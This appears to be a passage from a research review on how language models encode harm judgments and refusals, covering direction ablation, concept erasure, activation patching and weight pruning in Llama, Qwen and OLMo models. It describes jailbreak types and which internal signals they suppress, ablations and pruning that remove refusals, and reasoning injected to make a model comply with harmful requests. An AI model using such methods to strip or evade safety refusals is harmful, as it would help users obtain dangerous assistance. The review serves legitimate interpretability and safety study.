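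Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by comparing activations at different positions in the prompt. A chat model receives the user's words followed by a few fixed markers that close the user's turn. The researchers had noticed that models refused harmful requests much less often without these markers, which suggested that part of the refusal forms there. They therefore recorded activations at the last token (a word or fragment of a word) of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt.

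They examined harmful requests that Llama2, Llama3 and Qwen2 accepted and harmless ones that the models refused. At the end of the instruction, activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests, and activations for refused harmless requests were closer to those for other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, activations instead grouped by whether the model would accept or refuse the request. The differences in mean activations at these two positions gave a harm direction and a refusal direction, respectively, whose cosine similarity in Llama2 was only around 0.1.

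Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request made the models refuse it. To test whether the directions did different things, Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No." The typical results were as follows.

| Request | Change to the activations | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | None | No |
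| Making a cake | Harm direction added | Certainly |
| Making a cake | Refusal direction added | No |
| Making a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Making a bomb | Harm direction subtracted | No |
| Making a bomb | Refusal direction added | No |

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the third row that the refusal direction makes a model refuse a cake recipe while still judging it harmless. But in the last row, the direction also produces "No" about the bomb, where "No" is wrong, so the "No" about the cake could simply be the word that the direction promotes. When a reader raised a related objection, they replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by directly eliciting words of refusal. The test therefore doesn't establish what the model judges while the refusal direction is active.

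The evidence about the harm direction is much better. This direction normally makes models refuse. If it did so only by promoting words of refusal, adding it should have left the answer about the cake as "No," but the answer changed to "Certainly."

Subtracting the harm direction from the request about the bomb comes close to removing a harm judgment, but it pushes the request toward the harmless side, so it adds wrong information rather than removing information. The appended question measures only what the model says about the request, while the reverse case also depends on whether the model would still decline to help with it. A researcher would need to measure both under the same intervention.

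Zhao and colleagues also found that harm directions differ between kinds of risk, while refusal directions are more alike. Similarly, Maruyama and Pace found that the directions for privacy violations and hate speech in OLMo-3 differed substantially from the general harm direction. Erasing one average harm direction may therefore remove most of the signal for violence but leave much of the signal for privacy violations.

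### How the two directions diverge

The overlap between the harm and refusal directions also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions throughout Llama-3.1-8B from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, using the same two positions as Zhao and colleagues. The directions were most similar around layer 12. They diverged in later layers, especially from layer 20 to 28, and were nearly at right angles at layer 27. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern.

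Deleting the harm direction also deletes any part of the refusal direction that lies along it. If the two directions have cosine similarity c, √(1 − c²) of the refusal direction's length remains. At a similarity of 0.1, more than 99 percent remains, but at 0.9 only 44 percent would. An experiment in the middle layers could therefore damage refusal directly while seeming to remove only the recognition of harm.

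Chua and colleagues also studied successful jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. At layer 27, a prompt that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. Requests hidden in computer code suppressed both. Prompts that reworded the request suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active. This last result looks like a small-scale version of the reverse direction, except that the model still complied, so an active refusal signal at one layer does not prove that a model will behave well.

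In all three cases, a harm signal reappeared once the model began writing its answer, though it was weaker for the requests hidden in code. The model's own words had evidently provided new evidence. If an erasure covered only the prompt, the model could still recognize harm while writing its answer.

Developers can change how closely the two signals go together. The HARC method trains a model to activate both on harmful requests and neither on harmless ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the average attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model complies with, by a factor of 4.67. It also brought the two directions much closer together in the layers it targeted. Erasing the concept of harm in those layers would probably remove more refusals than in the original model, so the answer to the reverse question may depend on the model's training.

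### Deleting the harm direction

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, report the closest thing to a direct test. They mainly wanted a way to detect harmful requests with little compute. For each layer, they computed a harm direction from activations at the end of the prompt. They found that harmful requests move steadily further along this direction from layer to layer, while harmless ones stay near zero. To see whether the direction affects what a model does, they removed it at the single layer where this movement was steepest, typically between layers 14 and 18. They tested 200 jailbreak prompts that the models would normally refuse, and used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge whether the first 50 tokens of each answer were a refusal.

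| Where they deleted the direction | Refusals, Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals, OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| Steepest layer | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| Layer 4 | 89.0% | 90.5% |
| Layer 30 | 88.0% | 86.5% |

After one small edit, the models gave 67 and 69 fewer refusals out of 200, a drop far too large to be chance. The much smaller effects at layers 4 and 30 show that deleting a direction alone doesn't cause this. But layers 14 to 18 might be unusually sensitive to any change, and Mohammad and Bayazıt did not delete a random direction there for comparison. A fair comparison would draw random directions that follow the activations' own pattern of variation, as Reblitz-Richardson does when testing whether more of the refusal direction lies within a set of moral directions than chance would predict. Mohammad and Bayazıt conclude that the deleted direction marks a point that causally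 determines safety behavior. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) uses the same kind of deletion more cautiously, to test whether a direction is relevant, without claiming to establish the causal mechanism.

The larger problem is that the experiment included no harmless requests, so the published numbers don't show whether selective refusal survived. If Llama-3.1-8B refused 5 percent of harmless requests after the deletion, its refusal gap would be 0.56. Its refusals would then correctly sort 78 percent of an equal mix of harmful and harmless requests, and some information about harm must have survived. If it refused 61 percent of harmless requests, the same rate as for harmful ones, the gap would be zero and selective refusal would have collapsed.

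They also did not measure whether the models could still recognize harm when asked, so the 61 percent of refusals that remained do not show that refusal can survive the loss of knowledge about harm.

### Why most of the refusals remained

Incomplete erasure is the most likely explanation. Mohammad and Bayazıt deleted a classifier's direction, as in the last column of the worked example, so a difference between the means may have remained. Plenty of information about harm also lies outside any single direction. When they replaced the harm directions in their detector with random ones, it still reached an F1 score of 77.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 86.3 for the real directions. (F1 accounts for both missed harmful requests and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.)

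The deletion may also have happened at the wrong layer for some refusals. If the model recognizes harm by layer 12 and begins to form a refusal there, deleting the harm direction at layer 15 leaves that refusal in place, even though it depended on recognizing harm. Deletion can also come too early, because later layers can rebuild the signal from the words of the prompt, and some kinds of harm don't show up until later. In Llama-3.1-8B, the signal for violence first became clear around layer 9 on average, but the signal for social stereotypes only around layer 19.

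The model might also have a second route to refusal that bypasses the concept of harm, but the redundancy of its refusal signal doesn't establish one. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* found one direction whose deletion throughout a model stops refusals. *refusal is redundantly distributed not localized* repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with a separate refusal direction for each layer. Deleting these directions at every layer except layer 12 worked as well as deleting them at all 32, so deletion was unnecessary even at the layer that had supplied the original direction. However, every copy of the refusal signal could derive from the same recognition of harm. To demonstrate a second route, a researcher would have to show that refusals stayed selective after all copies of the harm signal were gone.

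The overlap between the harm and refusal directions makes it hard to tell why the other refusals disappeared. Mohammad and Bayazıt computed their harm direction at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model refuses. They deleted it near layer 12, where Chua and colleagues found harm and refusal most alike. Their harm direction therefore probably overlapped substantially with the refusal direction. If so, the experiment partly repeated the known result that deleting a refusal direction stops refusals, and the fall from 94.5 to 61 percent overstates how much refusing depends on recognizing harm.

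The result also depends on the method of deletion. Harmless requests lie near zero on this direction, so setting a harmful request's value to zero makes it look harmless in that respect. LEACE would instead give both classes the same mean, somewhere between their original means. The model might then refuse nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on where that mean falls relative to whatever threshold it uses. A drop in refusals after zeroing is therefore expected, because zeroing gives the model false information about the request. The drop doesn't show how the model would behave with no information about whether the request is harmful.

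### Erasing harm everywhere

*LEACE* offers a partial remedy called concept scrubbing. The researcher erases the concept from the first layer's activations, runs the edited activations through the next layer, computes a new edit for that layer's output, and continues to the end of the model. If a later layer rebuilds a linear signal, the next edit removes it. *LEACE* used concept scrubbing to measure how much language models rely on information about parts of speech.

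For harm, the scrubbing would have to cover every position in the prompt and in the answer as the model writes it. The researcher should compute the harm direction at the end of the user's instruction, separately for each kind of risk, and check how much of the refusal direction each edit removes. One direction per risk might still miss the moral subspace, a larger set of directions that carry moral content. If refusals stayed selective while the model answered questions about harm no better than chance, that would be good evidence for a second route, provided no nonlinear trace of harm remained.

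Nonlinear traces are harder to rule out. Nonlinear classifiers can readily recover a concept after linear erasure, as Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) note in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. One older approach trains an eraser against a nonlinear classifier that tries to detect the concept, but a classifier trained afterward can often find it again. A recent method called Obliviator minimizes a statistical measure of dependence that also captures nonlinear relationships. It erases more of the concept but doesn't guarantee that nothing is left.

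Simai and colleagues instead train two networks. An encoder turns the activations x into a code z, and a decoder reconstructs x from z and the true value of the concept, c. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes any statistical dependence between z and c. Because the decoder receives c separately, z doesn't have to contain it. If the reconstruction is perfect and z is completely independent of c, z provably retains everything about x except the concept. Real training only approaches these conditions. On a collection of short biographies, the method removed gender from BERT's activations while preserving profession better than Obliviator did.

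This method would be awkward to use on a working chat model. The next layer needs activations in their original form, and the decoder can supply them only if it is given a value for the concept. Entering "harmless" every time would mark every request as harmless. Random values would remove the information, but they would be wrong about half the time.

The more basic difficulty is that the proof assumes the concept varies independently of everything else worth keeping. This is plausible enough for gender and profession, since a surgeon's biography can change from a man's to a woman's and still be about a surgeon. Harm is different because moral properties, as philosophers say, supervene on the facts, which means that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. No one can make the embezzlement request harmless without changing something else in it, because the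 deception and the missing money make it harmful. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that when a concept is entangled with other content in this way, no method can erase the concept perfectly and also preserve the other content perfectly.

If a researcher removes only the model's internal verdict about harm and keeps the facts behind it, a later layer can recompute the verdict from those facts unless the researcher also deletes the weights that compute it.

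## Which moral information a refusal uses

A model may contain a lot of moral information that its refusals don't depend on, and erasing that information could leave the refusals unchanged. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of the moral content refusals use, mainly in OLMo-3-7B, by swapping parts of the model's activations between matched requests. Refusal depended on only a small part of the moral content in OLMo-3-7B, but on much more of it in Llama-3.1-8B.

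### Building a moral subspace

Reblitz-Richardson used three datasets to capture moral content more broadly than a harm direction does. Moral Stories describes people acting well or badly, Understanding Fables contains short tales with a moral to infer, and ETHICS contains everyday statements, such as one about someone admitting the truth in a job interview when a lie would have won the job. For each dataset, the average activations on moral texts minus the average on neutral texts gives one direction. The moral subspace consists of all combinations of these three directions, so it has three dimensions out of the model's 4,096.

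The three directions are related but distinct. The fables direction has a cosine similarity of 0.53 to a pooled moral direction, and the ETHICS direction only 0.36, so using only one dataset would miss a lot. But using too many directions is also a problem. It takes 385 directions to cover 90 percent of the variation in the differences between moral and neutral texts, and even random directions lie mostly inside a subspace that large, so the subspace no longer isolates moral information.

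OLMo-3's refusal direction lies mostly outside the moral subspace, but this is weak evidence that refusal has no moral content. The direction comes from the last marker before the model's answer, where activations vary in only about 15 effective dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, tested the method at that marker on directions already known to be moral. They scored between 0.40 and 0.47, while random directions matched to the activations' own variation could reach 0.557. Because known moral directions score lower than random ones can, the test can't rule out moral content in refusal.

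### Swapping part of an activation

Interchange patching avoids this problem by changing the activations and observing the effect. For example, the researcher runs the model on the request for help with embezzlement and on its harmless counterpart about keeping clean records, and saves the activations from both. The model then processes the first request again, with activations from the second in place of its own. If the replaced activations carried information that refusal depends on, the activations at the end of the prompt should move along the refusal direction, away from refusing.

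In the same run, the researcher also records movement along a moral judgment direction, which separates activations that precede an approving verdict from those that precede a disapproving one.

To find out which information matters, the researcher swaps only a slice of the activation:

x′ = x + P(y − x)

Here x is the activation for one request, y is the activation for its twin, and P keeps only the part of their difference that lies within the chosen slice. If the slice is the whole space, x′ equals y. The transfer is the movement caused by swapping the slice divided by the movement caused by the full swap. A transfer of 0 means swapping the slice has no effect, and 1 means it reproduces the full effect.

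The first run used 23 pairs of requests, with these results for refusal.

| Part swapped | Change in the refusal signal | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −0.0833 | 100% |
| Moral subspace | −0.0282 | 34% |
| Everything outside the moral subspace | −0.0636 | 76% |
| Harm direction alone | −0.0261 | 31% |
| Three random directions | −0.0005 | Under 1% |

The moral subspace clearly affects refusal more than random directions do, but the harm direction alone has nearly as much effect as the whole subspace. With the harm direction taken out, the rest of the subspace changed refusal by only 0.0133. The confidence interval excludes zero, but the effect is smaller than the 0.0238 that the experiment could reliably detect. For judgment, the moral subspace accounted for about 52 percent of the full effect, a larger share than for refusal.

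### Widening the slice

Three dimensions might be too few to contain the moral content that refusal uses. Reblitz-Richardson therefore built a larger set of directions from the differences between paired moral and neutral texts, ordered them by how much those differences vary along each one, and swapped the first 1, 3, 8 or 16. A second batch of 19 request pairs brought the total to 42.

| Directions in the slice | Judgment transfer | Refusal transfer |
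|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Adding more directions to the slice kept increasing its effect on judgment, but its effect on refusal stopped growing after three. Even with sixteen directions, about 76 percent of the information that affects refusal lies outside the slice. Random directions transferred almost nothing, no matter how many were used. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusals depend on a harm cue, while its judgments draw on much broader moral content.

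The evidence that refusal uses little of the broad moral content is stronger than the evidence that it uses harm. The harm direction alone had a transfer of 0.33 on the 42 pairs, which leaves about two thirds of the full effect unexplained. The rest could come from the topic of the request, particular words, or other signs of harm that a single direction misses. Any of these might keep the model refusing after an erasure, and none necessarily requires much understanding.

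The gap between judgment and refusal is also less certain than it looks in the table. For the original three-dimensional subspace, the difference in transfer is 0.21, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the matter would take about 140 pairs. The wider slices have no interval for the gap. At sixteen directions, the interval for refusal runs from 0.13 to 0.41, well below judgment's 0.66, but the judgment figure is also uncertain. The 19 new pairs gave a similar refusal curve (0.05, 0.22, 0.16, 0.20), but the result counted as indeterminate under the rules set in advance. The new pairs also don't retest the judgment curve, because it comes from one set of pairs common to both batches.

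These measurements are of signals inside OLMo-3, and its refusal signal seldom leads to a refusal. The model refused only about 17 percent of requests at the worst level of a scale that runs from planning a household budget to laundering money from an illegal sale. A swap can therefore change the refusal signal without changing any answers. Swapping part of an activation can also work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, which is a known problem with the method.

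A single author, Reblitz-Richardson, did all of this work with one set of tools, and the conclusion changed as the data grew. With 11 pairs, refusal seemed to use features outside the moral subspace. With 23, the finding was that the subspace moved refusal less than the full swap did. The present account replaced that finding after the widening experiment. Reblitz-Richardson published these changes along with the data and the rules fixed beforehand, which makes the result much easier to check. So far nobody seems to have repeated it independently.

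### Other model families

Reblitz-Richardson compared Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3 at layer 12 instead of layer 16, the layer used in the main OLMo-3 experiment, because Llama's refusal is determined in earlier layers than OLMo-3's. Swapping out harmful content weakened Llama's refusal signal at layers 8, 12 and 14 but had almost no effect at layer 16.

Llama's refusal transfer was 0.85 and its judgment transfer was 0.79, while the harm direction alone gave 0.59. Llama's refusals therefore seem to depend on moral content about as broadly as its judgments do. This may be why removing refusal from Llama also damaged its moral judgment, since deleting a refusal direction that carries moral content would also delete some of that content.

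A richer harm cue, spread over several directions, doesn't explain the broad result for Llama. Reblitz-Richardson built a four-dimensional set of harm directions, which captured only 0.21 of the moral content driving Llama's refusals. A similar set built from differences in sentiment captured 0.24, so this moral content is as closely related to positive and negative tone as it is to harm.

OLMo-3 looks less distinctive at layer 12, where its refusal transfer was 0.43 and its judgment transfer 0.53. That is a gap of 0.10, compared with a gap of 0.42 at layer 16 with the widest slice. Llama's refusals still use far more of the moral content than OLMo-3's do, but OLMo-3's gap between refusal and judgment depends heavily on the layer.

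Qwen2.5-7B falls in between. Its refusal transfer was 0.54 with sixteen directions, against 0.38 with the harm direction alone, so its refusals probably use more than a single harm cue. Its judgment transfer was 0.12 higher, but with only 19 pairs the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.25, so refusal and judgment could be equally broad.

Reblitz-Richardson did no swaps in GPT-OSS-20B, so the evidence for that model is only correlational. While the model reasons, its refusal direction has a cosine similarity of 0.49 to the harm direction and 0.13 to the rest of the moral subspace. In the prompt, the similarity to harm is 0.977, but the refusal and harm directions come from largely the same requests there, so they could hardly have differed.

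Post-training may explain some of the variation. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. It used Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and found a separate direction for each in every pretrained model. Post-training made care easier to separate from social convention in Llama-3.1-8B, but made all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B.

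Yu and colleagues also added these directions to the models' activations and recorded how answers to a moral questionnaire changed. Post-training made Llama-3.1-8B more responsive, with the average effect growing from 0.41 to 1.42, while the Qwen models became two to four times less responsive. This fits only loosely with the finding that Llama's refusals draw on more moral content, because they tested questionnaire answers rather than refusals and did not include OLMo-3.

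### How moral is the moral subspace?

Comparing moral texts with neutral ones picks up anything the moral texts have in common, including features unrelated to morality. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) made stricter comparisons in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* by writing pairs of phrases that differ in a single respect. One moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking the child. Other pairs concern prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip), manners, taste or evidence. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed.

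In each of 14 models, the researchers picked the ten attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) that most affected moral answers. These heads served every kind of evaluation, accounting for the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on other normative pairs (a ratio of 1.00). Removing them reduced the models' preference for the better option by about a fifth to a quarter in both moral and non-moral cases. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, which the researchers did not write, removing the heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39 percent.

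When asked, the models could still identify which kind of standard applied to each phrase, matching the human raters 81 to 92 percent of the time. But this information had little effect on their moral verdicts. Removing the direction for specifically moral words weakened those verdicts by only 2 to 11 percent in seven of the eight models tested.

An experimenter trying to erase value knowledge could remove whatever marks an act as a moral matter, but this would barely change the model's verdicts, so most of the value knowledge would remain. Erasing the components that moral and other evaluations share would also damage judgments about camping trips and table manners. If refusals then dropped sharply, the loss of moral knowledge might not be the cause. However, Liga and colleagues measured sentence completions without a chat format, and it isn't known whether refusals use the same heads.

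Erasing a single average moral direction would also leave too much moral information behind. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of six moral foundations, the usual five plus liberty, in small pretrained models. The six directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts built the same way. So the foundations share a component, but a fairly small one. If every pair of directions had a similarity of exactly 0.26, each direction would have a similarity of √((1 + 5 × 0.26)/6), or about 0.62, to their average. Erasing that average would leave about 79 percent of each direction's length.

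Information about how a moral question is framed can also affect a model's verdict, even though it isn't part of the verdict. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) found one activation direction for whether a question asks about rules or consequences, and a nearly independent one for whether the act is acceptable. Pushing a Qwen model's activations along the first direction shifted its verdicts by an average of 1.715, compared with 0.778 and 0.640 for two random directions.

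The framing classifier was perfect on familiar templates but only 59 percent accurate on 32 newly written items, where a keyword search got 75 percent. If a moral direction similarly depends on the phrases used to find it, erasing it may leave the same knowledge available under different wording. An experimenter would need to check this on phrasings that weren't used to choose what to erase.

### What erasing moral content should do

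The transfer results suggest how much of a signal should remain after erasing a slice. If the slice carries a fraction R of the signal, and the effects of different slices add up, then 1 − R should remain. The first OLMo-3 run reasonably supports the assumption that effects add up, since the shares inside and outside the moral subspace total 110 percent, with an interval that includes 100.

| Model | Refusal signal left | Judgment signal left |
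|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, layer 16 | 76% | 34% |
| OLMo-3-7B, layer 12 | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 | 15% | 21% |

These figures assume that the whole slice disappears, including its harm content. Leaving the harm content in place should preserve more of the refusal signal. In the three-dimensional OLMo-3 subspace, the moral content apart from harm accounted for only about 16 percent of the effect on refusal, so roughly 84 percent should remain.

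So erasing broad moral content from OLMo-3 while leaving the harm cue should spare most of its refusals but seriously damage its moral judgment. In Llama, the same erasure should damage moral judgment and also eliminate many refusals. Nobody appears to have tested this. The forecast for Llama is less certain because its harm direction alone had a transfer of 0.59 and its moral slice 0.85, which add up to much more than the whole even though the two overlap only partly. Simple subtraction may therefore exaggerate the damage, and the remaining harm cue could support more of Llama's refusals than the table implies. The percentage of a signal that survives also does not translate directly into a percentage of refusals, because the loss a model can sustain before it stops refusing depends on how far above its refusal threshold it started.

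Survival in OLMo-3 would be only a modest form of the reverse direction, because the harm cue would remain.

In a related test, Reblitz-Richardson removed the judgment direction from OLMo-3's activations at layer 16, and refusals of 100 harmful requests rose from 62 to 74. No request changed from refusal to acceptance, and deleting random directions changed no outcomes. Accuracy on 120 moral questions was 0.742 before the deletion and 0.758 after it, so the model kept its moral judgment and the result doesn't show that refusal can survive without it. The test also had no harmless requests, so the model may just have become more cautious.

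The same method gave a strange result for the refusal direction, which is a reason not to rely on the method. Deleting that direction at layer 16 increased refusals to 78, with 33 requests newly refused and 17 newly accepted. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction by editing OLMo-3's weights, refusals disappeared.

### Giving the model a verdict

GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it answers, so an experimenter can insert a judgment into that reasoning. When Reblitz-Richardson started the reasoning with an argument that a harmless request would help someone do harm, the model refused all seven harmless requests tested. With so few cases, the true refusal rate could be as low as 65 percent. Starting the reasoning with an argument that a harmful request was benign made the model comply with six of ten requests it had been refusing, and with five of ten when the test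 was repeated.

This only loosely resembles a restoration test, which would tell a model what it can no longer recognize. GPT-OSS-20B changed its behavior to match outside judgments, but it had lost no knowledge, and the judgments were false. They also appeared in its reasoning, where the model may treat them as its own earlier conclusions.

More seriously, the study's sample argument for refusing ends with "the safe action is to decline," so the model may have been completing that decision rather than acting on the claim about harm.

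## Deleting the weights that support judging harm

Deleting the weights a model uses to judge whether a request is harmful should stop later layers from recomputing that judgment. Orgad and colleagues deleted such weights from Qwen2.5-14B. Afterward, the model answered "no" whenever they asked whether a request was harmful, but it still refused most harmful requests.

This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing the reverse direction, though it is not as close as it looks, because deleting the weights may have done little more than stop the model from answering "yes."

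### How the method chooses weights

Researchers call the deletion of weights pruning. To find the weights behind some ability, Orgad and colleagues give the model a prompt together with an example response that shows the ability. They compute the loss L, which is low when the model assigns the response a high probability. Each weight W then gets a score:

score(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

The second factor, the gradient, is the rate at which the loss changes as W increases. Setting W to zero changes the weight by −W, so the loss should change by roughly minus the score. For example, if a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1. Deleting the weight would raise the loss by about 0.1, so the weight was helping to produce the response. If the gradient were +0.2, deleting the same weight would make the response more likely.

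Engineers who prune a model to make it smaller usually ignore the sign of this score. Orgad and colleagues keep the sign because they want only the weights that push the model toward the response.

Many of those weights also matter for ordinary tasks, so the researchers score every weight a second time on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers from which they exclude safety-related examples. This time they ignore the sign, because a weight that matters in either direction is worth keeping. They then set to zero the weights that rank near the top of the first ranking but not the second.

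They applied this to four abilities and, after each deletion, measured all four.

| Ability | What the model receives | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Generating harm | A harmful request | How useful the answer is to the person asking, from 0 to 1, according to a classifier |
| Refusing | A harmful request | The share of answers with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" |
| Explaining harm | A harmful request, with an instruction to analyze why it is harmful | Quality from 1 to 5, according to another language model |
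| Detecting harm | A harmful or harmless request, with a yes/no question about whether it is harmful | The share of correct answers |

Detecting harm in this sense is a harm judgment, the middle grade of value knowledge. Explaining comes closer to understanding why something is harmful.

### A model that always answers "no"

The researchers deleted the weights for detecting harm in Qwen2.5-14B and measured explanation quality with refusal bypassed. They also measured the original model's yes/no answers with refusal bypassed.

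| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests called harmful | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests refused | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Explanation quality (out of 5) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| TriviaQA, a test of factual questions | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Average accuracy on zero-shot benchmarks (tests given without worked examples) | 0.66 | 0.51 |

At face value, the model lost its judgment of harm completely and kept about four fifths of its refusals. It didn't become more useful to wrongdoers either. With refusal bypassed, its answers to harmful requests scored 0.07 for harmfulness, down from 0.17, and they were as coherent as before. (In a talk about earlier results, Orgad (2026) had said that this deletion made Qwen's answers to harmful requests completely incoherent, so the outcome may depend on details of the procedure.)

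But the altered model also answered "no" for every harmless request. Its average accuracy across harmful and harmless requests was therefore 50 percent, the same as answering "no" without reading them. These answers carry no information about harm, though the model may still contain information about harm that they don't reveal.

### Losing "yes"

The detection test depends on a single word. If the example responses used for scoring came from harmful requests, the correct response was always "yes," and the method would have searched for weights that make "yes" more likely after this question. Some of those weights might help the model recognize harm, but others might only turn that recognition into the word "yes," and deleting those alone could produce the same test result.

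Deleting these weights could stop a model from reporting harm while leaving it just as able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose the model computes a harm score that averages 3 for harmful requests and −3 for harmless ones, and when asked whether a request is harmful, it answers "yes" if the score is above zero. If the deletion lowers every score by 5, the averages become −2 and −8. The model now nearly always answers "no," but the averages are still 6 points apart. Psychologists call this a change in bias without a change in sensitivity.

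This would be fairly easy to check. A researcher could compare the probability the model gives to "yes" on harmful and harmless requests, even though it always answers "no". The researcher could also ask whether each request is *safe*. A model that answers "no" to everything would be right about every harmful request and wrong about every harmless one.

The altered model's average on the zero-shot benchmarks fell from 0.66 to 0.51, five times its drop on TriviaQA. This may be because the model could no longer answer "yes", which would hurt its score on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions among the benchmarks that Orgad and colleagues cite. Broader damage to the model's reasoning could also explain the drop. The researchers report that the model kept at least 95 percent of its original general ability. Its TriviaQA score meets that standard, but its zero-shot average is only 77 percent of the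 original. Separate scores for each benchmark would help distinguish between the two explanations.

The quality of the model's explanations barely fell, which is another reason to doubt that it lost its knowledge of harm. This evidence is limited because the model is told that the request is harmful and only has to give reasons. Someone with no opinion about the request could still invent plausible objections to it. A useful control would be to ask the altered model why a request for a cake recipe is harmful. If it readily made up dangers, its good explanations of real harms would be weaker evidence that it kept this knowledge.

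Still, a high grade requires more than general disapproval, because the grading model graded answers on coverage of the different risks, accuracy and clear reasoning. The grades fell by more than half after another deletion, described below. It would be odd if a model could explain accurately why stealing a database hurts people but lacked the knowledge that it is harmful. The simplest explanation is that the altered Qwen still had most of the relevant knowledge but could no longer express it in answer to one question.

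Pruning may also be poorly suited to removing knowledge. When Orgad and colleagues tried to delete the weights behind factual recall, the models lost their ability to write harmful text at roughly the same rate as they lost facts. The researchers could not isolate factual knowledge as they had isolated the ability to write harmful text. Even after they pruned that ability, fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples partly restored it, which suggests that the underlying knowledge had remained in the model. Orgad said in the talk that the method was never meant to make a model unlearn anything.

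A similar retraining test for detection could show whether the altered Qwen retains information about harms it no longer recognizes. If retraining on a few yes/no examples about malware were enough for it to recognize hate speech and threats again, that information must already have been in the model, because it could hardly have come from the malware examples.

### Whether the refusals are still selective

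Even if the deletion did remove the model's judgment of harm, its refusals would have to be selective to show that good conduct had survived. Orgad and colleagues don't report how often this model refused harmless requests, which is needed to calculate its refusal gap. They could have measured that rate by giving the altered model the harmless counterparts of the harmful requests, which they had already generated for the yes/no test, without the question attached.

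The TriviaQA score shows that the altered Qwen doesn't refuse everything. A refusal can't be a correct answer to a trivia question, so a model that gets 66 percent right refuses at most 34 percent of the questions. Its refusal gap between harmful requests and trivia is therefore at least 0.47. But the trivia questions aren't matched in topic to the harmful requests, so a model could produce this gap without any notion of harm.

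The original Qwen almost perfectly distinguished requests for harmful help from prompts that mention something harmful without asking for help with it. After the deletion, the model mostly refused both. Its refusal rate on prompts asking it to explain why a request was harmful rose from 1 percent to 66 percent (±16 points).

One would expect this behavior from a model that has a harm cue and little else to guide it. Orgad similarly describes refusal as "kind of like a stupid detector" that fires at harmful content whatever the context. In this account, the model's understanding of the request normally overrides the detector, but when pruning damages that understanding, the model falls back on refusing.

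Other deletions partly support this idea. After the researchers deleted the weights for generating harm, Qwen refused 99 percent of requests for an explanation and 91 percent of the yes/no questions, although its judgment was largely intact when they bypassed refusal. So refusals can surge after damage that leaves most of the model's knowledge of harm in place. But they do not surge after every deletion. Qwen refused none of the requests for an explanation after the researchers deleted the explanation weights.

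The 81 percent figure may also be too high, since the researchers counted refusals by looking for certain phrases. As Orgad acknowledged in the talk, an answer can contain one of these phrases and still help at length. After losing its generation weights, Qwen similarly apologized in 73 percent of its answers to harmless questions about personal finance, but it nearly always answered anyway and refused outright only 1.4 percent of the time. Llama-3.1-8B did refuse, and its refusal rate on the same questions rose from 2.3 to 70.1 percent. Orgad and colleagues did not publish this test for the model without detection weights.

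The model's low harmfulness score makes it unlikely that many of the 81 percent were apologies followed by real help with a crime. It is less certain what the model would do with a harmless request on a sensitive subject.

### Deleting explanation or refusal instead

The table below compares several kinds of damage to Qwen2.5-14B in the same experiments. Judgment accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on harmful and harmless requests.

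| Weights deleted | Judgment accuracy | Harmful requests refused | Explanation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 100% | 5.0 |
| Detection | 50% | 81% | 4.5 |
| Explanation | 80.5% | 98% | 3.7 |
| Refusal, smaller deletion | 81.5% | 4% | 3.7 |
| Refusal, larger deletion | 53% | 19% | 2.4 |

Deleting the explanation weights is in some ways a more interesting test of the reverse direction, because it targets the understanding of harm. Qwen's explanations got worse, but its refusals hardly changed. However, the loss was only partial, and some of it was in fluency, since the explanations' coherence fell from 1.00 to 0.71.

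With refusal bypassed, deleting the weights raised the harmfulness of Qwen's answers from 0.17 to 0.51, a change that could not be seen in its refusal rate of 98 percent. The original model often avoided giving useful help even when it could not decline, and the altered model was much worse at this. Orgad and colleagues suggest that some of the deleted weights contributed to refusal.

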